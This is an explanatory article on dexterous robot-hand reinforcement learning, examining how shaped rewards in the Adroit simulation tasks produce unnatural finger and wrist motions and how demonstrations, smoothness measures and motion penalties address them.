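# Unnatural robot hand motions under shaped rewards, and their correction with human demonstrations

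## What does a shaped reward tell a robot hand, and what does it leave out?

Dexterous manipulation is the branch of robotics that studies how multi-fingered hands pick things up, turn them and use them as tools. Programming such a hand directly is hard because it has more than twenty joints, and its contacts with an object form and break as the object moves. Since the late 2010s, many researchers have instead used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries movements, receives a numerical score for the results, and gradually shifts toward movements that score well.

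Simulated robot hands trained with shaped rewards can complete their tasks, but they often use finger and wrist motions that no person would use, some of them unfit for a physical robot. In *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017) called the results of reinforcement learning without human examples "successful yet erratic". Their simulated tasks became a standard test, and the reward formulas are short enough to read term by term, so they are a good place to look for the cause of these motions.

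### Policies, returns and rewards

Reinforcement learning divides time into short steps. At each step the program reads the current state (for a hand, mostly joint angles and the positions of the palm and the object) and sends a command to every joint. The rule that maps observations to commands is called the policy, and Rajeswaran and colleagues used a neural network for it. The network outputs an average command for each joint, and the program draws the actual command at random from a bell curve centered on that average, so that the hand keeps trying small variations.

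After each command a formula, the reward function, produces a number: the reward for that step. An engineer writes this formula in advance. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Rajeswaran and colleagues rated a policy π by its expected return divided by the number of steps T:

$$\eta(\pi) = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

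Training consists of raising this number. The program runs a batch of attempts, estimates which commands led to better totals than usual, and changes the network to make those commands more likely. If two policies have the same η, training does not favor either one, even if a person watching the two hands would. Rajeswaran and colleagues normalized each update, so it depends on the relative sizes of the reward terms, and multiplying every term by ten does not affect it.

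The simplest reward to write is a sparse one, which the hand collects only for completing the task. It is also the hardest to learn from. An untrained hand waves about above the table, never lifts the ball, and gets the same score on every attempt, so the program has no better attempts to learn from. A shaped reward, also known as a dense reward, gets around this by adding something at every step for partial progress, such as a shorter distance between palm and object. On the ball-carrying task, Rajeswaran and colleagues found that training from scratch on the sparse reward made no progress at all. With a shaped reward the hand reached 95% success after 880 rounds of training, which is about 98 hours of simulated practice. (They used the word "sparse" rather loosely. Their sparse rewards for the door and hammer tasks include a running cost for the distance still to go.)

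Shaping is therefore more than a convenience, at least for a hand that learns without examples. It also requires the engineer to decide which kinds of progress to reward.

### The Adroit hand and its four tasks

Adroit is a robot hand of roughly human form with 24 joints: four each in the first, middle and ring fingers, five each in the little finger and thumb, and two in the wrist. The experiments use a simulated copy of it in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that models contact and friction. Google DeepMind later acquired MuJoCo and made it open source, according to *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* by the Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source software for reinforcement learning, including the current version of the Adroit tasks. In that version, the hand sits on a movable arm, and the two together have up to 30 driven joints, according to the foundation's *Adroit Hand*.

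The policy sets a target angle for each joint rather than a force. It outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each joint, the software scales that number to the joint's range, and an actuator drives the joint toward the resulting angle. The forefinger's bending joints range from 0 radians (straight) to 1.6 radians (slightly past a right angle). This format doesn't limit how much a command can change between steps, so a policy can command a straight finger at one step and a fully bent one at the next.

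| Task | Joints under command | What the hand has to do | Success condition (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocate | 30 (24 hand, 6 arm) | Pick up a ball and carry it to a target point in the air | Ball within 5 cm of the target |
| Pen | 24 (hand only) | Turn a pen in the hand to match a target orientation | Cosine of the angle between pen and target above 0.95, or about 18 degrees |
| Door | 28 (24 hand, 4 arm) | Undo a stiff latch and swing the door open | Hinge past 1.4 radians, about 80 degrees |
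| Hammer | 26 (24 hand, 2 arm) | Pick up a hammer and drive a nail against up to 15 newtons of friction | Nail within 1 cm of its final position |

The simulator varies the layout from one attempt to the next. In the relocate task, the ball starts anywhere in an area of 30 by 45 cm and the target floats 15 to 35 cm up, so one memorized movement is not enough. The success thresholds vary a little between papers. *Physics-Based Dexterous Manipulations with Estimated Hand Poses and Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same door bonuses but a success threshold of 1.0 radian, about 57 degrees. The tasks are still used. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) uses the hammer, pen and door tasks, and *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2026) uses the hammer and ball tasks.

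Every success condition in the table concerns a ball, a pen, a door or a nail, which is reasonable for testing whether the task got done. The shaped rewards have far more terms, and the question is whether any of them concern the hand.

### The relocate reward, term by term

Farama Foundation's *Adroit Relocate* lists the parts of the current shaped reward for carrying the ball. Put together, they make this formula:

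$$r = -0.1\,\lVert p-b\rVert + \mathbf{1}[b_z>0.04]\,\bigl(1-0.5\,\lVert p-g\rVert-0.5\,\lVert b-g\rVert\bigr) + 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[\lVert b-g\rVert<0.1] + 20\cdot\mathbf{1}[\lVert b-g\rVert<0.05]$$

Here p, b and g are the positions of the palm, the ball and the target (the goal). The double bars stand for straight-line distance in meters, and b with the subscript z is the ball's height. The bold 1 equals one when the condition in its brackets holds and zero otherwise.

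The formula penalizes the distance between the palm and the ball. Once the ball is more than 4 cm up, the formula adds a point and also penalizes the distances from the palm to the target and from the ball to the target. The hand earns a bonus of 10 when the ball is within 10 cm of the target, and a bonus of 20 when it is within 5 cm.

The documentation is unclear about whether a ball within 5 cm of the target earns both bonuses or only the larger one. In the supplementary notes to *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, the bonuses are separate terms of a sum, so the ball earns 30. The current environments are a reworking of that older code, so 30 is very probably right for them too. The old and new rewards differ in one detail, the weight on the distance from ball to target, which was 0.01 in 2017 and is now 0.5.

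At a single step near the end of a successful attempt, the palm might be 6 cm from both the ball and the target, and the ball 3 cm from the target. Since targets float at least 15 cm up, the ball must be off the table.

| Term | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Palm to ball | −0.1 × 0.06 | −0.006 |
| Ball off the table | | +1 |
| Palm to target | −0.5 × 0.06 | −0.030 |
| Ball to target | −0.5 × 0.03 | −0.015 |
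| Ball within 10 cm | | +10 |
| Ball within 5 cm | | +20 |
| Total | | 30.949 |

With the 2017 weight the total would be 30.964.

Two hands in this position can both score 30.949 while holding the ball very differently. The first keeps still and holds it as a person would, with the thumb on one side and the fingers curled around the other. The second wedges it between the thumb and little finger, with the forefinger sticking straight out and the middle finger flapping. The formula contains three points in space, and only one of them, on the palm, is part of the robot. It has no term for any of the 22 finger joints, the direction the palm faces, or how fast anything moves.

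The fingers matter indirectly, because a hand that drops the ball loses the bonuses. This rules out the many postures that fail to hold the ball, but it doesn't rank the rest. With 22 finger joints and a small ball, there must be a vast number of those.

The reward also favors speed, even though it has no term for it. The episode does not stop when the ball reaches the target. By default it continues to 200 steps, and the hand collects about 31 points for every step the ball spends at the target. While the ball is still in transit, say 20 cm from the target, with the palm 6 cm from the ball and 20 cm from the target, a step earns only about 0.8 points. A policy that snatches the ball and gets it there ten steps sooner therefore gains about 300 points. The reward does not penalize the snatching or account for what a sudden movement would do to a motor or a tendon.

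### The hammer reward and its speed penalty

One might answer that the engineer forgot a term and should add it. The hammer reward has such a term. In the version that Farama Foundation's *Adroit Hammer* documents, the formula is:

$$r = -0.1\,\lVert p-h\rVert - \lVert k-n\rVert - 10\,d - 0.01\,\lVert \dot q\rVert + 2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{hammer lifted}] + 25\cdot\mathbf{1}[d<0.02] + 75\cdot\mathbf{1}[d<0.01]$$

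The letters p, h, k and n are the positions of the palm, the hammer, the hammer's head and the nail's head, and d is the distance the nail still has to travel. The term with the dotted q is the speed penalty, which subtracts a hundredth of the square root of the sum of the squared joint velocities in the simulation. There are 33 velocities: 26 for the arm and hand, six for the free movement of the hammer and one for the nail.

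The speed penalty is small compared with the reward for driving the nail. If all 26 joints of the arm and hand turn at 1 radian per second, a moderate pace, and we ignore the motion of the hammer and nail, the penalty is 0.05, because the square root of 26 is about 5.1. At 10 radians per second, fast enough to bend a straight finger joint fully in about a sixth of a second, the penalty rises to 0.51. A driven nail earns 100 points per step if the two bonuses add up, as they do in the 2017 formula. For the speed penalty to cancel that, each of the 26 joints would have to spin at nearly 2,000 radians per second, or more than 300 full turns per second.

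A hand that thrashes loses about 0.46 points more per step than one that moves calmly, or 92 points over a 200-step episode. It still scores slightly higher than the calm hand if thrashing the whole time lets it drive the nail in just one step earlier.

In principle, even a tiny penalty can affect what the hand learns. If two policies drive the nail at exactly the same moment, the slower-moving one has the higher return, and a perfect optimizer would find it. But actual training estimates how to improve the policy from a limited batch of randomly varied attempts, and half a point is easily lost among swings of a hundred. The documentation calls the penalty minor and gives its purpose as "to bound the velocity of the bodies in the environment", which sounds more like a guard against runaway motion in the simulator than a standard of good movement.

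The 2017 version was stricter. The supplementary notes give the penalty a weight of 0.1 and apply it to the velocities of the hand's joints. At that weight the thrashing hand pays about 5 points per step, and over an episode it falls some 900 points behind the calm one, roughly what nine steps with a driven nail are worth. That is a real price, even if a blow hard enough to finish ten steps early would still cover it. (The notes also award the 75 points for a nail within 10 cm of its final position, where the documentation has 1 cm. The success condition in both is tighter than 10 cm, so the older figure may be a misprint.)

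The rewards for the other two tasks depend less on how the hand moves. Farama Foundation's *Adroit Door* also lists a speed penalty, with a weight of 0.00001. The same thrashing would reduce the reward there by about 0.0005 points per step, against bonuses of up to 20 for an open door, and the 2017 formula had no speed term for the door. The pen reward is perhaps the most striking of the four, because every term describes the pen even though the base of the hand is fixed and the fingers and wrist do all the moving. Farama Foundation's *Adroit Pen* lists a small penalty for the pen's distance from its target, a term for how well the pen's orientation matches the target's, bonuses of 10 and 50 for a close match, and a penalty of 5 for dropping the pen.

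Even a heavy speed penalty would discourage only speed, so a hand that held the hammer in a contorted grip but moved it slowly would lose almost no reward. A penalty term can fail because its weight is too small to matter or because it measures something other than what the engineer cares about.

### Rewards that do include the fingers

A shaped reward can also include conditions on the fingers, and some later work has added them. In *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025), the hand receives a reward for lifting an object only after passing a contact test that treats the thumb separately from the other fingers. Up to a height of 2 cm, the lifting reward grows with the height, to a maximum of 2 points. Above that, it starts at 15 points and shrinks as the errors in the object's position and orientation grow. Such a contact test can rule out scooping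 the object up on the back of the hand, for example, but it doesn't constrain how the touching fingers bend or what the idle ones do.

*SimToolReal* (2026), on robots that handle tools, uses a reward with the familiar stages of approach, lift and goal, but it measures the approach from the fingertips, whereas Adroit measures it from the palm. It also includes a term for smooth motion. The hand earns points for approaching the object or the goal only when it gets closer than it has been so far, so hovering nearby earns nothing. The bonus for lifting comes at most once per episode. Adroit's relocate reward keeps adding points as long as the ball stays put.

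These rewards measure more about the hand than Adroit's do, and presumably they exclude more bad movements. But each added term constrains only the quantity it measures. The fingertip term, for example, uses the average distance from the fingertips to the object, and many hand shapes give the same average. To get a human grip from these terms alone, an engineer would have to know in advance which quantities distinguish a human grip from all the others that work, and weight each one heavily enough to matter against the success bonuses.

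A reward is underspecified when it gives equal or nearly equal scores to behaviors that its designer would rank very differently. The relocate reward is underspecified about finger posture, which none of its terms include, and the current hammer reward is underspecified about speed, which appears in a term too small to matter.

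## What did hands trained on shaped rewards do?

Rajeswaran and colleagues first trained the simulated Adroit hand without human examples. They wanted to know whether existing algorithms could learn the four tasks, whether the resulting policies would cope with changes in the environment, and whether the movements would look human and be safe for a physical hand. They had numerical results for the first two questions. The claim about unnatural motion concerns the third, for which they had only pictures, a video and their own judgment.

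### Which training runs succeeded

They tried two algorithms. From each batch of 200 two-second attempts, natural policy gradient computes a direction g in which to change the weights of the policy's network. A small change to some weights can alter the hand's behavior enormously, while a large change to others hardly matters, so the algorithm corrects for this before it takes a step:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \sqrt{\frac{\delta}{g^{T}F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g$$

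Here θ stands for the weights and k for the training round. F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly a change in the weights changes the policy's commands. Every update has the same size δ as measured by F, and the engineer sets δ in advance. The algorithm then discards the batch and collects a new one.

Deep deterministic policy gradient, or DDPG, stores its old attempts and learns from them repeatedly. It trains a second network to predict the return after a command and shifts the policy toward commands with high predicted returns. This can greatly reduce the practice needed, but errors in the predictions carry over directly into the policy, and the algorithm is notoriously sensitive to its settings and to the random numbers it starts from.

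Rajeswaran and colleagues scored each policy by the share of 100 attempts that met the success condition. With sparse rewards, the hand never succeeded by chance on the ball, hammer or door task, and neither natural policy gradient nor DDPG learned them. The pen task was the exception, probably because the pen starts in the hand, where random finger movements will sometimes turn it the right way. With shaped rewards, natural policy gradient reached high success rates on all four tasks, but DDPG still failed despite considerable tuning.

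The table gives the simulated practice that natural policy gradient needed to reach 90% success.

| Task | With shaped reward | With sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Relocate | 880 rounds (98 hours) | Did not learn |
| Hammer | 448 rounds (50 hours) | Did not learn |
| Door | 146 rounds (16 hours) | Did not learn |
| Pen | 864 rounds (96 hours) | 2,900 rounds (322 hours) |

With a hundred attempts, a measured success rate of 90% is accurate to within about six points either way, which is precise enough to tell learning from not learning. But because DDPG failed, all the odd motions that Rajeswaran and colleagues reported from successful hands came from a single algorithm, which limits the findings that follow.

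### The motions in the pictures

Rajeswaran and colleagues printed four still images of these hands, each with a short caption. In the first, the hand is picking up the ball with a finger in an "unnatural, socially unacceptable" position, presumably a raised middle finger. The caption doesn't suggest that the hand held the ball badly. The reward had no term for the finger joints, so the gesture didn't reduce it.

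Two of the images show unnatural grasps of the hammer. These are more informative because the grasps appeared even though the hammer reward did penalize joint speed.

The last image shows the hand using its wrist unnaturally to undo the door latch. The shaped reward for this task combines terms for the door's opening with a penalty for the distance between palm and handle. Rajeswaran and colleagues point out in their supplementary notes that the reward doesn't encode the need to turn the latch first, so the program must discover that step by trial and error. Any wrist movement that happens to turn the latch is then rewarded when the door opens, and training makes that movement more likely.

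There is no image of the pen task, even though it depends on the fingers more than any of the others.

Radosavovic, Wang and colleagues, none of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, examined the question again in *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2020). They trained one policy by reinforcement learning alone and others with demonstrations, then compared episodes side by side. The hand trained by reinforcement learning alone could carry the ball to its target, but it "does not exhibit realistic behavior". They saw the same general trend on the other three tasks, including the pen task.

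This makes it unlikely that the original group just had a few unlucky runs. But Radosavovic and colleagues ran much the same experiment, with the same simulated hand, tasks and natural policy gradient, and they also showed selected episodes and collected no ratings.

Other hands in other simulators have behaved similarly. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a different algorithm from the same broad family to train simulated Shadow hands, a five-fingered commercial design, on 20 tasks, most of which needed two hands. They describe overstretched hand poses and fingers that twist around each other after a throw.

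Qin, Su and Wang (2022), in *From One Hand to Multiple Hands*, trained a simulated four-fingered Allegro hand to open a door. When trained without demonstrations, the hand pressed down hard on the handle and opened the door purely by friction, whereas with demonstrations it learned to grasp the handle. The success rate was 69% without demonstrations and 65% with them, a gap much smaller than the variation between training runs. Nobody could have told from the success rates alone that the hands were opening the door differently.

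### What happened when the ball changed

Rajeswaran and colleagues also tested the ball-carrying policy on different balls. They trained it on a ball of one mass and size, then ran it without further training on balls with masses from about 0.2 to 1.4 and sizes from about 0.02 to 0.05 in the simulator's units, presumably kilograms and meters. The policy had overfitted to the training ball and could not handle the variation.

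Some of this brittleness has little to do with the reward. The policy's inputs were the hand's joint angles and the positions of the palm, the ball and the target. It had no touch signal and no reading of the ball's mass or size, so it could not directly detect that a ball was heavier and needed a firmer grip. A policy trained on only one ball with these inputs will probably be brittle under any reward.

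Rajeswaran and colleagues tried to remedy this by training on many different balls, with the shaped reward and no demonstrations. This failed to produce a robust policy in roughly the time that a single ball had taken, though longer training might have worked. Policies trained with demonstrations on the same single ball were more robust, so lack of variety can't fully explain the weakness of policies trained on the shaped reward alone.

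### Is the reward to blame?

Rajeswaran and colleagues attributed both the strange motions and the brittleness to the use of shaped rewards to convey human knowledge. They argued that people have robust strategies for picking things up and hammering nails but find it hard to express that intuition as a mathematical reward.

The reward formulas fit this explanation well, but a proper test would change only the reward, and the from-scratch experiments did not do that. *ViViDex* (2024), a paper on learning from human videos, came closer. In one experiment on a relocate task, it kept its own reward for the approach to the object but replaced the reward for the next stage with one for keeping the object close to a reference path, with no constraint on the hand. This produced "unnatural robot actions", which is good evidence that leaving the hand out of the reward is enough to cause the problem,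 even when the reward specifies the object's motion in detail.

The shaped reward may not be the only cause of strange motion. Adroit's command format also lets a joint's target jump across its whole range in one step. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) reports that, with this format, several learning methods earned high returns on the door and hammer tasks through unrealistic actions that exploited simulator bugs. The paper's main method learns from examples of completed tasks and does not need a shaped reward, so such a reward can hardly be necessary for strange motion. To get more skillful policies, the researchers built versions of the tasks in which each command sets a joint's target relative to the joint's position.

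Both causes probably operated together in the 2017 hands.

### Four complaints under one word

"Unnatural" can mean that a motion looks odd, that it is jerky, that the policy behind it is brittle, or that the motion would damage a real hand. Researchers often treat these problems as one, but they can occur separately. A hand can move smoothly and still look odd, for example if it raises its middle finger as it works. A carpenter's hammer blow is jerky because the hammer stops abruptly on the nail, but it doesn't look odd. An ugly grip may hold any ball, including heavy ones that an elegant grip would drop.

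The 2017 evidence that the motions looked odd consists of four images, the video and the researchers' own description. They wrote that it is "hard to mathematically quantify the quality of generated behaviors", which is fair, but they could have asked other people to judge the videos and counted the answers, as Ding and colleagues later did. Five people watched pairs of videos of the same task and picked the more human-like hand, taking 10 to 20 seconds per pair.

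In each of the final round's 500 comparisons, viewers saw one hand that had received extra training to look human and one that had not. They preferred the hand with extra training in 36% of comparisons and the other in 13%, and were not sure in 51%. They were told to choose only when they saw a clear difference, and "not sure" may sometimes have meant that both hands looked equally strange. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the four chosen stills, which show that the odd motions happened but not how often a viewer would have noticed one.

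Rajeswaran and colleagues called the hand motions "erratic" and "noisy" but reported no measurements of either quality. They could easily have computed jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, from a record of the joint angles. The measurement would have to exclude the random variation that training adds to every command, because that variation makes a hand tremble whatever its reward.

**Brittleness** is the only one of the four that they measured, and they did so on one task, in simulation, by varying two properties of a ball. Qin and colleagues later found something similar on a physical Allegro hand. They trained policies in simulation, with three training runs per method, and ran them on the real hand from nine starting arrangements. The policies trained without demonstrations moved familiar objects to the target in 22% of attempts (six of 27) and turned a mug upright in about 4%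 (one of 27). Those trained with demonstrations moved familiar objects to the target in 78% of attempts.

In simulation, the hand trained without demonstrations picked objects up with only two fingers. On the real robot, the objects slipped out. In this case, the policy with the odd-looking grip was also brittle, because two unstable contacts leave little margin for error when real friction differs from simulated friction.

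In *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhu, Gupta and colleagues trained a physical three-fingered claw to turn a valve, both from scratch and with demonstrations. The policy trained from scratch coped worse than the demonstration-trained one when the valve started at a different angle, but better when the researchers added random noise to the commands and sensor readings.

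Rajeswaran and colleagues listed safety on physical hardware among their questions, but they ran nothing on a physical hand and reported no forces or motor temperatures that might have helped answer it. It is reasonable to worry that a hand moving this erratically would break, but the 2017 results don't show that it would.

Experiments by Zhu and colleagues give some evidence against it. The researchers trained their claw from scratch on physical hardware, with rewards for progress on the task and no penalty on movement. It learned to turn a valve in about seven hours and to flip a box in about four, and succeeded in all ten test attempts at each task. The researchers reported that training without a movement penalty "still produced safe behaviors". The claw has nine joints and sturdy motors, and can run for up to 24 hours without damage, so a more delicate hand with 24 joints might have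 fared worse.

Training did put the hardware at risk. *Dexterous manipulation with reinforcement learning* (2018), a post by the same group on the robotics news site Robohub, reports that the hands often heated up quickly because they had to try so many exploratory actions, and that the researchers had to pause to avoid damage. A policy trained in simulation and then moved to a real hand avoids most of that wear, even if its finished motion looks strange.

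A reward written without human examples can also produce motion that works on a real hand. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a policy trained in simulation on a few dense terms for reaching the goal, plus regularizers, which are extra terms that discourage unwanted behavior. The policy used no human data and ran on a physical LEAP hand with 16 joints without further training. The researchers also varied friction during training and carefully matched the simulated motors to the real ones, so the result cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

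## Can unnatural or unsafe motion be measured and penalised directly?

Several parts of motion quality have standard measures, although Rajeswaran and colleagues thought it hard to quantify. Researchers who study walking robots, stroke and human reaching have scored shakiness and effort for years, and a robot hand's joint sensors supply most of the data these scores need. Engineers can penalise a fault directly by subtracting its score from the reward, provided they can compute that score at every step.

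### Jerk and the human arm

Since acceleration requires force, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) indicates how suddenly the forces on a joint rise and fall.

People keep jerk low when they reach for something. The hand travels in a nearly straight line, and its speed rises and falls in a single bell-shaped curve. In 1985, Flash and Hogan proposed an explanation: of all the ways to cover the distance in a given time d, people use the one with the smallest total squared jerk:

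$$\int_0^d \left(\frac{d^3x}{dt^3}\right)^2 dt$$

For a movement that starts and ends at rest, the solution is a single curve, which *Invariant properties of upper limb movement trajectory control* writes as:

$$x(t) = x_0 + (x_f - x_0)\left(10\tau^3 - 15\tau^4 + 6\tau^5\right), \qquad \tau = t/d$$

Here x₀ and x_f are the start and end points. The hand reaches the midpoint halfway through the movement time, and its top speed is 1.875 times its average speed. Once the endpoints and duration are fixed, the formula has nothing left to adjust, which makes its match with real reaches impressive. Katayama (2025), in *Computational model to reproduce fingertip trajectories and arm postures*, writes that the model reproduces both straight reaches and reaches through an intermediate point, but proposes an alternative in which people minimize changes in muscle stress. Whichever model is right, the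 finding concerns an arm moving freely, and fingers that press on an object may follow other rules.

In a robot, jerk matters because a command that suddenly reverses the force on a joint loads its gears or tendons almost at once. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026) call reducing jerk vital for avoiding damage when a policy is transferred to hardware, though they did not measure damage.

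### Scoring smoothness

Raw jerk is a poor score for smoothness because it depends so heavily on speed. If a finger makes the same movement in half the time, its velocity doubles, its acceleration quadruples and its jerk goes up eightfold, yet the movement is no shakier than before. In *On the analysis of movement smoothness*, Balasubramanian, Melendez-Calderon and colleagues (2015) therefore require a smoothness score to be independent of a movement's size and duration. Root mean square jerk, a common choice, fails this test. Dimensionless jerk passes it:

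$$\text{DLJ} = -\frac{(t_2-t_1)^3}{v_{\text{peak}}^2}\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\left|\frac{d^2v}{dt^2}\right|^2 dt$$

Here v is the speed of a movement lasting from t₁ to t₂, and the factor in front of the integral cancels the effect of the movement's size and duration. The paper prints the duration to the fifth power, evidently a misprint, since the units cancel only with the third power. Small errors in sensor data grow each time a program computes a rate of change, and Balasubramanian and colleagues found this score very sensitive to noise.

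Their alternative is spectral arc length, or SPARC. Any record of speed over time is equivalent to a sum of waves of different frequencies. A single smooth reach consists mostly of slow waves, and shaking adds faster ones. SPARC plots the strength V̂ of each frequency ω, relative to the strength at zero frequency, and measures the length of the resulting curve:

$$\text{SPARC} = -\int_0^{\omega_c}\sqrt{\left(\frac{1}{\omega_c}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{d\hat V}{d\omega}\right)^2}\,d\omega$$

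Shaky movements produce a longer, bumpier curve and a more negative score. The cutoff ω_c adapts to each movement to exclude frequencies too weak to matter. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that a systematic review found SPARC to be the only valid smoothness measure for reaching and grasping after a stroke.

Research on robot hands often uses simpler scores. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) reports the root mean square jerk of the commanded joint angles, which is fair as long as the policies under comparison take about the same time. *LAMP* (2026), which trains policies on a real hand, measures jitter in the commands a:

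$$J = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2}\lVert a_{t+2} - 2a_{t+1} + a_t\rVert$$

Suppose one finger receives the commands 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 while another receives 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.1. Both commands change by 0.1 per step, but the first finger closes steadily and has zero jitter, while the second trembles and has a jitter of 0.2. According to *LAMP*, jitter can break the contact between finger and object and cause the hand to drop the object.

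No smoothness score has a fixed passing mark, because some tasks require stops and sudden changes of speed even from a skilled person. Balasubramanian and colleagues warn against comparing smoothness between completely different tasks. A jerk figure for the Adroit hammer task would therefore mean little without a figure for another policy, or a person, hammering the same nail.

### Effort and distance from human motion

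Torque is the turning force at a joint. Torque multiplied by the joint's speed is mechanical power, and power added up over time is mechanical work. A hand squeezing a ball as hard as it can without moving does no work, but its motors apply a large torque and heat up. A finger waving in the air needs little torque at any moment, but its motors keep doing work.

None of these measures depends on what a human hand would do. Christen, Stevšić and Hilliges (2019), in *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction*, used one that does. They recorded pairs of people shaking hands, clapping hands and touching index fingertips, and then trained a simulated Shadow hand to take the part of the second person. At each step, the reward subtracts the robot's distance from the recording:

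$$r^{I}_t = -K_p\sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\lVert \hat p^{\,i}_t - p^{\,i}_t\rVert - K_\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{24}\lvert\hat\alpha^{\,j}_t - \alpha^{\,j}_t\rvert$$

The p terms are the positions of the five fingertips, the α terms are the 24 joint angles, and a hat marks the recorded value. The weights w_i are larger for the fingertips that come closest to the other person's hand. Unlike jerk or torque, this measure can count a posture as wrong even if the hand reaches it smoothly and without effort, but it requires a recording that fits the situation.

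### What observers preferred

Christen and colleagues also tested whether people notice the difference. They showed 116 participants 11 pairs of videos, each in random left-right order. One hand in each pair had trained with the imitation reward above and the other without it, and both started from the same position. Participants rated which motion looked more natural on a five-point scale. A mean of +2 would indicate that everyone found the imitation-trained hand much more natural, and −2 the reverse.

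| Interaction | Preferred hand without imitation reward | Both the same | Preferred hand with imitation reward | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 31.1% | 15.2% | 53.7% | 0.26 |
| Hand clap | 2.3% | 3.4% | 94.2% | 1.44 |
| Fingertip touch | 20.6% | 54.3% | 25.0% | 0.07 |
| Handshake, imitation not smooth | 66.4% | 12.9% | 20.6% | −0.64 |
| Hand clap, imitation not smooth | 7.8% | 12.9% | 79.3% | 1.00 |

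The difference was clearest in the hand clap, because people make a characteristic movement before clapping and the hand trained without imitation took the direct route. There was little visible difference in the fingertip touch.

The last two rows are the most useful for anyone writing a reward. The imitation reward could produce visibly unsmooth motion when the robot started far from any recorded pose, and Christen and colleagues deliberately included such cases. Viewers rejected the unsmooth handshake but still preferred the unsmooth clap. Smoothness and resemblance to a person both affected the ratings, and neither always outweighed the other, so a reward that gives them the same relative weight in every task would probably get some tasks wrong.

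The study is limited to hands touching another hand rather than handling an object. Even without the imitation reward, the hand's reward included a final pose from the human recordings. The ratings therefore measure the effect of adding a recorded path to a recorded end pose, which is a smaller change than replacing an Adroit-style reward.

Very smooth motion can also look slightly unnatural. In *Integrated jerk as an indicator of affinity for artificial agent kinematics*, Hirose, Nishikawa and colleagues (2020) animated the index finger of a robot hand closing toward its thumb. One version followed the minimum-jerk curve, and eight others added increasing amounts of smooth random wobble. Twenty-two people compared every pair on a laptop and chose the more natural one. They generally preferred smoother motion, but ranked the minimum-jerk version second. Their favorite had a little wobble,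 with about as much jerk as the researchers had measured in human fingers.

Nine other people who viewed the same animations in virtual reality found an even rougher version most natural. The differences between neighboring versions were too small to separate them, and only one joint moved. Still, an engineer who minimizes jerk may make the motion smoother than people find natural.

### Records of wear and damage

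The other reason to penalise motion is to protect the hardware. Several groups have described how physical hands wear out, and none identifies unnatural motion as the main cause.

*DeXtreme* (2022) trained policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on a physical Allegro hand. The researchers filtered out rapid changes in the commands, which made the policies "very gentle", but the ribbon cables between the finger joints could still break or burn and disable the joints. The hand therefore needed regular checks and new cables. Most of the trials used a hand with a worn-out thumb, where a wire had come loose, and the policies still achieved many successes in a row.

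*Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) reports that the fingers of a LEAP hand gradually loosened with repeated use. The hand's joints overshot their targets, especially in fast motions, and its structure bent under load. The researchers therefore narrowed the range of several joints and capped their speed below the hardware's maximum. These limits apply regardless of how the policy learned to move, so they are a useful backup to any penalty in the reward.

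The hand's design also matters. *All the Feels* (2022) presents the D'Manus, a low-cost hand intended for robot learning. Its recorded breakages were three motor failures, one broken 3D-printed part and deteriorating wires, all of which non-experts repaired within half an hour. The copy used for the paper's experiments ran for more than 400 hours over eight months without breaking. *Getting the Ball Rolling* (2023) notes that policies can behave erratically when they first run on a real hand, and that high purchase and maintenance costs may discourage frequent trials.

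None of these groups compared breakages between hands that moved naturally and hands that did not. Breakages are also weak evidence about the reward, since a cable can break after months of gentle use, and a hand that survives a short test might still be wearing out faster than it should. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) wanted to base their penalty on the probability of damage, but they had too little data to estimate it, so they penalized sudden increases in contact force instead.

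### The usual penalties in one formula

Most penalties on motion are stand-ins of this kind. A reward with four common ones looks like this:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - w_a\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2 - w_\tau\lVert\tau_t\rVert^2 - w_p\sum_i\lvert\tau_{t,i}\,\dot q_{t,i}\rvert - w_l\,n_t$$

The engineer chooses the weights w. Here a is the command, τ the torque, q̇ the joint speed, and n the number of joints near the end of their range.

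**Change of action.** The first penalty squares the difference between each command and the previous one, so one big jump is penalised more than many small steps over the same range. In Adroit's format, a joint that crosses its whole range in a single step changes its command by 2 and incurs a penalty of 4 before weighting. Ten equal steps over the same range incur a total of only 0.4. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), on grasping and turning objects by touch, uses this penalty along with one on joint speed. The change-of-action penalty does not single out trembling, since the steady and trembling fingers in the jitter example would incur exactly the same amount.

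The second penalty, on torque, discourages straining. A hand needs some torque to hold anything, so a heavy penalty can produce a weak grip. *Closing the Reality Gap* avoids this in its grasping task by rewarding thumb torque that stays between a lower and an upper limit.

**Work.** The third penalty multiplies torque by speed at each joint, which discourages fingers from moving when they have no need to.

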